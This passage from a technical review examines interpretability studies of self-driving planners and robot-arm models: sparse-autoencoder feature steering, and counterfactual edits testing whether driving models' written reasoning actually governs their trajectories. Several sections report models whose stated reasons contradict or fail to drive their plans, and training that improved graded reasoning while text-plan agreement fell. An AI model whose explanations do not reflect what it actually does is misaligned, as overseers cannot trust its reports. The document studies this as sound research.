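| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The new EPDMS is also higher than the 0.524 that the original model scored without an SAE. The intervention changed the trained model's final output, so at least one of the three features influences which trajectory it chooses.

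The result is weaker evidence that these features encoded a specific mistake. Motzkus and Bernhard don't report what the three features represent. They suggest that feature 177 may cause undesirable behaviour, but a feature that lowers several scores may be working correctly, for instance by marking a candidate as dangerous.

The fall in progress suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the edited model chose shorter, more cautious trajectories. These are less likely to leave the road or hit something within four seconds, so almost any edit that favours slow candidates might have improved the same scores. To test this, one could leave the features alone, subtract a penalty from the scores of fast candidates that is just large enough to lower average progress to 0.538, and compare the resulting EPDMS with the edited model's.

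The paper doesn't report the effect of switching off three random features with similar activity. This control matters because the score is so sensitive. Changing only the SAE, with every feature left on, moved the EPDMS between 0.418 and 0.552 in the table above. That 0.134 range is larger than the 0.096 gain from switching off the three features.

The paper also does not state that the features were chosen on data separate from the NAVSIM evaluation set on which it reports the improvement. If the same scenes were used for both, some of the gain may be specific to those scenes. Choosing the features on one set of drives and testing them on another would show whether the gain carries over.

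Motzkus and Bernhard describe the result as improved closed-loop behaviour, but NAVSIM simulates only the four seconds after each plan rather than letting the model drive continuously. The scores therefore don't show how a more hesitant car would merge, cross a junction or keep up with traffic for several minutes.

### SMTS: one query between camera and plan

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, by Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, applies SAEs to SMTS, a planner built to make such an analysis easier. SMTS uses a single front camera. Its image encoder and a small adapter turn each frame into a 32 by 32 grid of visual vectors. A single query of 384 numbers initially encodes the route intent (left, right or straight) and four seconds of the car's past motion. The query then gathers information from the grid in each of four transformer blocks.

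The final query produces 50 candidate trajectories, each five seconds long. A scoring head predicts how far each candidate will be from the human driver's path, and the planner picks the one with the smallest predicted distance. Camera information can affect the plan only through the query. The car's current speed also affects the plan directly, because every candidate starts at that speed.

SMTS also has an auxiliary depth head, which reads the visual grid before the query does. The head is a side branch, so its depth map is not used to compute the plan.

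Gagvani and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the query after each block and focused on the last SAE. It has 384 features, at most 24 of which are active at a time. Its dictionary is no wider than the query, and results from Pach and colleagues suggest that a wider one would have separated concepts better.

### What the query's features represent

Gagvani and colleagues grouped features that were often active in the same scenes and found four groups. Two corresponded to driving straight, at low and high speed, and the other two to left and right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active group recovered the route intent with 98.3 per cent accuracy.

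This figure is weak evidence of how SMTS represents the road, because the route intent was an input to the query. It shows that the intent was still easy to decode after four blocks. The accuracies for the three intents (99.8 per cent for straight, 92.9 for left and 86.4 for right) also imply that between 78 and 89 per cent of the scenes were straight, so a rule that always answered "straight" would have been right that often.

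A better experiment measured how much the features depend on the image. The researchers combined 9,000 images with each of the three route intents and with two artificial motion histories, one for a stationary car and one for a car moving steadily at 5.96 metres per second. They then divided the variance in the 54,000 resulting sets of features among the inputs:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
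| Route intent | 26.1% |
| Past motion | 24.0% |
| Intent and past motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with intent | 7.2% |
| Image in combination with past motion | 6.9% |
| All three in combination | 4.4% |

The image alone accounts for 14.3 per cent of the variance, and its combinations with the other inputs account for another 18.5 per cent. An example of a combination would be the same junction changing the features more when the route turns left than when it goes straight. About a third of the variance therefore involves the image, so the query does not merely carry the route and past motion forward.

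The shares depend on the inputs that the researchers chose. They compared a stationary car with a moving one, and the two differ greatly in past motion. Comparing 5 with 6 metres per second would have reduced past motion's share and increased the image's. Some of the combinations are also unrealistic, such as a car that has been standing still while the camera shows a motorway.

The shares describe the features, not the planned trajectory. A feature may vary a lot without affecting the trajectory, or rarely change yet cause an emergency stop. Each of the 54,000 runs could also produce a trajectory, so the same calculation on the trajectories would have measured the image's share in the output.

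### Editing the image and watching the features

Gagvani and colleagues also edited camera images while keeping the route and past motion fixed. They used a vision-language model to propose changes to 1,000 scenes, which produced a suitable change for 615 of them, and made the edits with an image generator. The edits included 193 that turned a green light red, 145 that added a pedestrian and 46 that added a stop sign.

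In one example, turning the light red strongly changed a small set of features, and the plan switched from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the plan. The paper also shows failures. One edit placed a stop sign oddly, warped the scene and deleted parked cars. Another added a pedestrian on the pavement, away from the car's path. A third added a clearly visible stop sign, but the plan hardly changed.

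Editing the image changed both the features and the plan, as in Panda and colleagues' object removals. Because the edit changed the whole query at once, the features that responded most may not be the ones that changed the plan.

### Turning features up

Steering changes a feature directly. For each feature, the researchers took the 64 scenes in which it was most active and raised its strength in steps:

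aᵢ′ = max(0, aᵢ + α·sᵢ), with α = 0, 0.5, 1 and 2

The step size sᵢ is usually the feature's standard deviation when active, so α = 2 is a large increase. The decoder turned the edited features back into a query, and the rest of the planner produced new candidates and scores from it.

Feature 137 had the clearest effect on braking. At the highest setting, it increased braking by 0.72 standard deviations, and braking rose in all 64 scenes. Feature 326 moved the end of the plan sideways by 0.43 standard deviations, with a consistent effect in 95 per cent of its scenes. The strongest feature for curvature had a consistent effect in only 64 per cent.

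Changing these features clearly changes the plan, but it is less certain how much this reveals about what the features mean. A network's output usually changes roughly in proportion to a small change in its internal values, so pushing the query in almost any direction may produce a steady response. The paper reports no steering along random directions of the same length. It also selects the best of 340 active features for each measure, and some of 340 random directions would probably affect braking strongly too.

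Raising feature 137 makes the car brake more, even though the feature belongs to the group associated with driving straight at high speed, and the scenes where this group is most active involve slightly less braking than average. The result fits two explanations. The feature may represent a hazard that matters mainly at high speed, or raising it may have pushed the query into a state that real scenes don't produce.

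### Does a feature's response predict its effect?

The paper's most important causal test compares the image edits with steering. If a red light makes the car brake through a certain feature, that feature should become stronger when the light turns red, and raising it by hand should increase braking. If the feature instead becomes weaker when the light turns red, raising it should reduce braking.

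Gagvani and colleagues took the features that responded most to red lights, added stop signs and added pedestrians, and compared each feature's response with its effect on braking. The two were both positive or both negative in 61 per cent of cases, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The correlation between the size of the response and the size of the braking effect was 0.172, so one accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in the other.

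The paper interprets this as evidence that visually responsive features tend to change the plan as expected. The tendency is very weak, and the paper gives no confidence interval. With 60 comparisons, chance alone would produce at least this much agreement about one time in twenty. With 300, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, but a feature's response to the scene would still predict little about its effect on the plan.

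A comparison on unedited scenes gave similar results. In 57 per cent of cases, features that were more active when the planner braked harder also increased braking when steered, and those that were less active reduced it. For curvature, the direction of the association matched the direction of the steering effect in only 40 per cent of cases. Sideways movement had the strongest correlation, at 0.69, but the directions matched in only 60 per cent.

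The low correlation doesn't mean that SMTS ignores red lights. Suppose that turning a light red changes four features, and that each has a fixed effect on braking:

| Feature | Change when the light turns red | Braking per unit (m/s²) | Braking caused by the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3.0 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| B | +1.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| C | +0.8 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| D | 0 | +3.0 | 0 |

The red light makes the car brake 1.6 m/s² harder, and the features account for all of that change. Across features, response to the light and effect on the plan (the two middle columns) have a correlation of −0.70. Feature A responds most but hardly affects the plan. Feature D would look like the best braking control in a steering test, although the red light does not affect braking through it. The light's influence depends on the product of response and effect, so looking at either one alone can miss it.

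The two measurements also used different scenes. The researchers steered each feature in the scenes where it was naturally strongest, but measured its visual response in scenes that were suitable for an edit. This matters because a feature may cause braking at a junction but have no effect on an open road. They also only raised features, so for a feature that falls at a red light, they had to infer the effect of the fall from the effect of raising it.

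A more direct test would apply activation patching to the features, using the same pairs of images. Copying one feature's strength at a time from the red-light run into the green-light run would show which features increase braking. Copying in the opposite direction would show whether the extra braking depends on them. This would avoid comparing averages from different scenes.

### Using the features to choose better trajectories

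Gagvani and colleagues also trained an adapter, a small network that corrects the scores of the 50 candidate trajectories. It predicts the scoring head's error from the SAE features, the candidate trajectory and its original score. The rest of the planner stays frozen. With the adapter, the average error of the chosen trajectory fell by 3.44 per cent.

In one control, the adapter received the original query instead of the SAE features and reduced the error by 2.74 per cent. In the other, a randomly initialised encoder of the same size replaced the trained SAE encoder and was trained together with the adapter, and the error fell by 2.86 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding a second scorer. Since the original error was 1.40 metres, the SAE features contributed less than one centimetre beyond the plain query.

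The adapter is a kind of probe. Its success shows that the query contains information about the quality of the candidates that the original scoring head didn't fully use. Zhang and colleagues found the same in diffusion planners. The adapter's success doesn't show that the SAE features determined which trajectory the original planner chose.

### Both studies intervene close to the output

The query in SMTS is the last representation before the candidate trajectories, and the vector in GTRS is the last one before the scores. A large enough change to either will almost certainly affect the plan, because the remaining steps have little other input. It was therefore likely that some features there would have an effect. It would be more informative to find that a feature with a known meaning has an effect and that comparable features don't.

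Neither study tests whether the planner uses what an auxiliary head displays. SMTS would suit this test because its depth head and query read the same visual grid. An engineer could train an SAE on that grid and look for features that make the depth head show a pedestrian 8 metres ahead. Switching them off should remove the pedestrian from the depth map. If the car then no longer brakes, and switching off equally active features elsewhere in the grid has no such effect, the planner relies on the same information as the depth map. If the pedestrian disappears from the map but the car brakes as before, the planner relies on something else, such as a second copy of the information.

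Gagvani and colleagues evaluated SMTS only on recorded drives, so neither study shows how a car with altered features would drive once its decisions began to change its sensor input.

### Steering robot arms in closed loop

Tests on robot arms have gone further in this respect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on vision-language-action models that control robot arms, and steered two features of π0.5 during simulated tasks. One feature is normally active when the gripper is directly above an object. Raising it made the arm move to the object and hover there without picking it up. The other is active while the arm carries an object to its destination. Raising it made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, in one case pushing a basket out of the way.

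These results are easier to interpret than a change in average braking, because the researchers had named each feature beforehand and the arm's behavior then matched the name. But they tested each feature on only three tasks, and they report that steering the features sometimes had side effects.

Such general features were rare. In the layer both came from, an automatic classifier labelled 32 of 2,044 features as general and the others as memorised, meaning they were active mainly in particular training episodes. The researchers trained the classifier on only 30 hand-labelled examples, so the proportion is approximate. In a version of the model trained on more varied data, about 5 per cent of the features in that layer were general. Driving models may memorise similarly, since NAVSIM contains many scenes from the same drives and places.

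Grant and colleagues found that switching off a single feature often had no effect. This was true for between 28 and 92 per cent of the combinations of concept and task they tested, depending on the robot model. They attribute this to several features carrying the same information. Similarly, a driving planner that doesn't react when one pedestrian feature is switched off may still be using other pedestrian features.

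They also argue that steering one feature can't show whether a robot is following an object or returning to the place where the object stood during training. To tell these apart, they recorded π0.5's internal values while a real arm did one task, then inserted them while the arm was supposed to do another. The arm did the recorded task in 44 of 52 trials, and in 1 of 48 with random values of the same size. When they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres and inserted the recorded values, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

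The "car ahead" features in GTRS are similarly ambiguous. They may represent the car, the junction where cars usually wait, or the low speed common there, and switching them off could change the plan in all three cases. Moving the car into the next lane, while keeping the junction and the speed the same, would show whether the features respond to the car or to one of the other two.

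## When the intermediate step is written reasoning

Gagvani and colleagues had to infer what feature 137 in SMTS might represent. Some vision-language-action models seem to make this kind of inference unnecessary, because they write out a reason before they plan, such as "slow down for the pedestrian on the crossing". That reason is easy to read, but it could still be a side output, like TransFuser's segmentation map. Researchers can again test this by changing the reason and checking whether the plan changes.

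### From scene to sentence to trajectory

In these models, a language model turns the camera images x and the ego status e into text c, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model then produces the trajectory y:

c ~ p(c | x, e)
y ~ p(y | c, x, e)

The symbol ~ means that the model draws the result at random, weighted by probability, so two runs on the same frame can give different reasons. Unlike a latent vector, the text is readable, and the model uses each token as input for what follows. But the second line also contains x and e. The planner can use internal states that never become words, as well as the images, so it may react to a pedestrian the text omits or ignore one the text mentions.

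NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write a single sentence, called a chain of causation, that links a driving decision to its causes. For every token of the input and the sentence, each of the language model's 36 layers stores two vectors, a key and a value. The key determines how strongly other tokens attend to that token, and the value is what they receive from it. A second network, the action expert, also has 36 layers. Each of its layers attends to all the keys and values stored in the matching layer of the language model (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026, *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*). Starting from random noise, the action expert produces a series of accelerations and curvatures, which a simple motion model converts into a 6.4-second trajectory.

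The action expert therefore receives the images, the ego history and the sentence together. The vectors stored for the sentence can also hold more information than its words. The model uses attention to the images when it computes the key and value for the token "pedestrian", so they may also encode where the pedestrian is.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, by Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, describes two other models that connect reasoning to action differently. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with action tokens, each of which stands for a movement from a fixed list. ORION answers a series of questions about the scene, but its planner receives one vector, the planning token, instead of the text, so the text can change the plan only by changing that vector. In another model, OmniDrive,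 the planning head doesn't take the written reasoning as input.

### NVIDIA's evidence that reasoning helps

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) argues that reasoning should be a working part of the driving model and not only an explanation for people. NVIDIA's researchers labelled each of 700,000 video clips with a driving decision and its causes. The labels may cite only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision, so that the model doesn't learn to give reasons based on information it didn't have.

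The researchers then fine-tuned the same 0.5-billion-parameter base model in three ways. The table gives the average error over six seconds for the best of six trajectories.

| Fine-tuned to produce | Ordinary clips | Challenging clips |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories only | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| Short movement descriptions and trajectories | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
| Reasoning and trajectories | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

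Reasoning lowered the error by about 5 per cent on ordinary clips and by 12 to 13 per cent on challenging ones. In closed-loop simulation of 75 difficult scenarios, the share of runs in which the car left the road fell from 17 to 11 per cent, with stated errors of 3 and 2 points. The paper also reports 25 per cent fewer close encounters, but this is a fall from 4 to 3 per cent, which is less than one scenario and well within the stated error.

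This training ablation changes several things at once. The reasoning labels may have improved the language model's internal features, and writing the sentence gives the model about 40 more tokens of computation before it plans. Either could improve the plan even if the action expert makes little use of the sentence's meaning. Running the trained model with a different sentence would distinguish these explanations from an effect of the meaning itself.

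The paper's experiments with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards, show that better reasoning doesn't necessarily produce a better plan. Another model graded the written reasoning from 0 to 5, and a fixed rule checked whether the reasoning and the trajectory described the same manoeuvre.

| Rewards used in training | Trajectory error | Grade of the text | Text and plan agree | Close encounters |
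|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Good reasoning | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Good reasoning, agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| Good reasoning, agreement, safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

When the researchers rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, the text improved greatly but matched the plan less often. Adding a reward for agreement between the two corrected this. The agreement score is a lenient test because it applies the same rule as the reward. A higher score could mean either that the plan has begun to follow the text or that the text has begun to describe a plan the model would have chosen anyway.

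### The decoupling hypothesis

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, also ran training ablations but reached the opposite conclusion. They built a dataset of about 50,000 samples from nuPlan's recordings of real traffic. Each sample contains camera images, a text input they call "priors" (the ego status, past path and navigation goal), and a reasoning text that GPT-4.1 wrote with access to the true scene data and the human driver's path. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on versions of the dataset with different parts removed, and scored its three-second plans out of 100.

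| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, priors, reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Images, priors | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Priors | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images, reasoning | 54.6 | 79.2 |

The model drove equally well without reasoning, and even without images, but much worse without the priors. Two other base models gave similar results. Song and colleagues propose that these models plan mostly from the priors and produce their reasoning as a by-product. They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis.

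The ablations alone are weak support for this claim. A model scored 92.5 without seeing the road, so the test hardly requires vision, and reasoning about the road had little chance to raise the score. NVIDIA's largest gains came on challenging clips and a longer horizon, where there was more room for improvement.

Song and colleagues' paper also now includes a direct edit of a trained model's reasoning, although Manalu and colleagues describe the study as lacking one. Song and colleagues replaced the decision in the model's text with an incompatible one from another scene and let the model continue to its plan. The scores stayed at 92.4 and 92.2. A driving score can miss small shifts, but a plan that followed the wrong decision would usually have scored worse, so this is good evidence that the model largely ignored the swapped text.

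In another test, the researchers mirrored the car's past path horizontally but kept the images unchanged. The plan switched sides with the path. In every output they inspected from one version of the model, the written reasoning still supported the correct direction while the plan went the other way.

Song and colleagues consider the disconnect a fundamental feature of current fine-tuning, partly because reinforcement learning didn't remove it. But they rewarded only position, speed and answer format, not agreement between text and plan. Rewarding that agreement reduced the disconnect in *Alpamayo-R1*. The hypothesis therefore fits the models they trained better than it fits driving models in general.

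### Five edits to the model's own text

Manalu and colleagues tested four released models without retraining them: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM, which adds language labels to nuScenes, and 349 driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. Each model first generated its reasoning as usual. The researchers then changed the text and reran the planning with the same images, ego history and random seed.

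They changed the text in five ways: deleting it, replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length, swapping the sentence containing the decision for one from another scene, having a language model rewrite it with a wrong decision, and negating it with a fixed template. For example, the template turned an instruction to stop for a pedestrian into a description of a clear path and an instruction to proceed.

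A model may react to any change of wording, so each scene also had a control in which a language model rephrased the reasoning without changing its meaning:

effect = d(plan after edit, original plan) − d(plan after paraphrase, original plan)

Here d is the average displacement (ADE). For scale, the researchers also measured how far blanking all the cameras moved each plan. The table gives the averages in metres.

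| Model and dataset | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | <0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

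Deleting the reasoning text or replacing it with filler changed AutoVLA's and ORION's plans more than altering its meaning did. Deletion and filler moved the plans by an average of 15.65 per cent of the blanking effect, compared with 3.26 per cent for the three changes of content. The larger figure doesn't show that the reasoning was useful, because the lack of reasoning where it normally appears may itself disrupt the model.

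Alpamayo-1.5 showed almost the opposite pattern. Changing the content of the sentence moved its plans by 14.48 to 19.46 per cent of the blanking effect, while deleting the sentence moved them no more than paraphrasing it did. A wrong sentence can evidently influence the plan, but the planner seems to work without any sentence, probably because it gets the same information from the images and the ego history. This makes it more likely that some of NVIDIA's gains from reasoning came from training on the labels, although the edits measure only how far the plan moved, not whether it got worse.

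According to Manalu and colleagues, the two Alpamayo models differ only in that Alpamayo-1.5 also went through reinforcement learning. Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly to rewritten decisions but hardly at all to swapped or negated ones, whereas Alpamayo-1.5 responded to all three. This suggests that training can strengthen the link between text and plan, though a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

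The comparison between model families is less reliable because the edits covered different shares of the text. The edits changed the whole chain of causation for the Alpamayo models, but only the justification that follows the recommended action for ORION, so ORION's recommendation apparently stayed in place. A planner that relied on the recommendation would have appeared unaffected by the reasoning.

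Subtracting the paraphrase effect can also understate the effect of meaning. Suppose new wording shifts a planned point 0.3 metres forwards and new meaning shifts it 0.4 metres sideways. An edit that changes both moves the point 0.5 metres from its original position. Subtracting the 0.3 metres due to wording leaves 0.2 metres, half the shift that the meaning caused.

### Is a blanked camera a fair yardstick?

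Blanking the cameras removes the road, the signs and every other road user, so even an important sentence about one decision could have a much smaller effect. When Panda and colleagues removed a person from the image, Alpamayo 1's plan shifted by 0.46 metres on average, less than the 0.64 metres by which a rewritten sentence shifted Alpamayo-1.5's plan. The two experiments used different set-ups, and Panda and colleagues did not subtract sampling noise, but the results suggest that one sentence can matter about as much as one object.

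It would be more informative to calculate how far the plan would move if it followed the edited text completely. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second might have its text changed from "keep speed" to "stop". If the car brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it ends up 39 metres behind the original plan after 6.4 seconds, with an average displacement of about 13.5 metres over that time. Changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" would move the plan by only about a metre if each nudge is half a metre.

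An average effect of 0.64 metres could therefore mean that the planner closely follows text about a nudge, or that it almost completely disregards an instruction to stop, which could endanger a pedestrian at a crossing. Separate results for each type of decision would distinguish these cases.

### Stated direction and driven direction

Manalu and colleagues also compared the model's unedited text with the accompanying plan. In scenes where the text committed to going left or right, they checked which side the planned trajectory ended on.

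| Model and dataset | Scenes in which text and end point agree | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance. For Alpamayo-1.5, the median end points of the "left" and "right" plans were only 1 centimetre apart. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the stated direction provides almost no information about where the car goes.

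However, which side the trajectory ends on is a poor measure for these models, because their text often describes a nudge, which *Alpamayo-R1* defines as a temporary shift to leave more room around an obstacle. By the end point, at 6.4 seconds, the car may be back in the middle of its lane.

Bends in the road cause a larger problem. A car that travels s metres along a curve of radius R ends about s²/(2R) metres to one side of its original heading. At 10 metres per second, s is 64 metres, so even a gentle curve with a radius of one kilometre moves the end point by about 2 metres. If the road bends left and the car correctly nudges half a metre to the right, it still ends about 1.5 metres to the left, and the test counts this as a contradiction. With bends in both directions and small nudges, agreement would probably be near 50 per cent, with almost no gap between the medians, even if every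 plan followed its text.

The high agreement between AutoVLA's text and its plan is also ambiguous, because the model receives a driving instruction as input. If that instruction is to turn left, the text and the plan can both follow it without the plan depending on the text. Changing the content of AutoVLA's reasoning has only a small effect, which fits this explanation.

The editing experiment could be a fairer test if the same scene were run with "nudge left" and with "nudge right", and one plan's sideways position were subtracted from the other's at each moment. The bend is the same in both runs, so it cancels out. Manalu and colleagues report only unsigned distances for their edits, which don't show whether the plan moved in the direction the new text specified.

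### Removing the object that the text names

Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to remove the object that the model had given as its reason, along with its shadow and reflections. They then ran the model again to get new text and a new plan. They prepared 157 such cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The new text never treated the removed object as still present, so the text does respond to the camera images.

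The plan did not always match the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first generated text about nudging right around a stopped truck. With the truck removed, the text changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed about the same. The paper doesn't report how often these mismatches occurred or how far the plans moved. It also doesn't test removing an object that the text does not mention. If that changed the plan more than it varies between repeated runs, the written explanation would have omitted a real cause.

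### Damaging the text and the plan separately

Kim and colleagues tried to make Alpamayo-1.5 smaller, but their experiments also provide evidence on whether its text and its plans rely on the same parts of the network. They used gradients to estimate how much each attention head and internal channel of the language model matters, separately, for predicting the next word of the reasoning and for predicting the trajectory. They then removed about 40 per cent of these units from every layer without retraining.

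The table compares the results of keeping the units that mattered most for one task or for both. The third column measures how unlikely the original model's reasoning is under the smaller model, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of accepted answers to questions about driving scenes.

| Units kept for | Trajectory error | Unlikelihood of the original text | Accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
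| No units removed | 0.84 m | 0.18 | 73.2% |
| Trajectory | 1.01 m | 0.59 | 37.0% |
| Reasoning | 1.58 m | 0.31 | 30.2% |
| Both | 0.95 m | 0.25 | 68.8% |

When Kim and colleagues kept the units for the trajectory, the plans got only moderately worse, but the model answered questions no better than one that always answers "yes", which would score 37.6 per cent. When they kept the units for reasoning, the reasoning text was better preserved, but the trajectory error nearly doubled. Plausible text is therefore not enough for a good plan, and the planner must also need other internal states. The experiment doesn't cleanly separate reasoning from planning, because the model with the reasoning units also failed at questions about the scene. It had kept more of its ability to write such sentences than of its understanding of the scene.

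When half of the units were removed from every layer, the version that kept the trajectory units did collapse, and its error rose to 2.82 metres. Its reasoning had also collapsed, so Kim and colleagues regard the result as consistent with the plan depending on the reasoning. But removing so many units probably also damaged the image features, which alone could ruin the plan.

In their gradient estimates, the units that mattered for the next word often differed from those that mattered for the trajectory, even when they looked only at the tokens of the written reasoning. The action expert thus seems to use information in the sentence's stored keys and values that the model doesn't need to continue the sentence. One could test this by keeping the words fixed and replacing only those keys and values with the ones the model computes for the same sentence when the crossing is empty. If the car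 then no longer braked for the pedestrian, the plan would depend on information in the keys and values that the words don't express.
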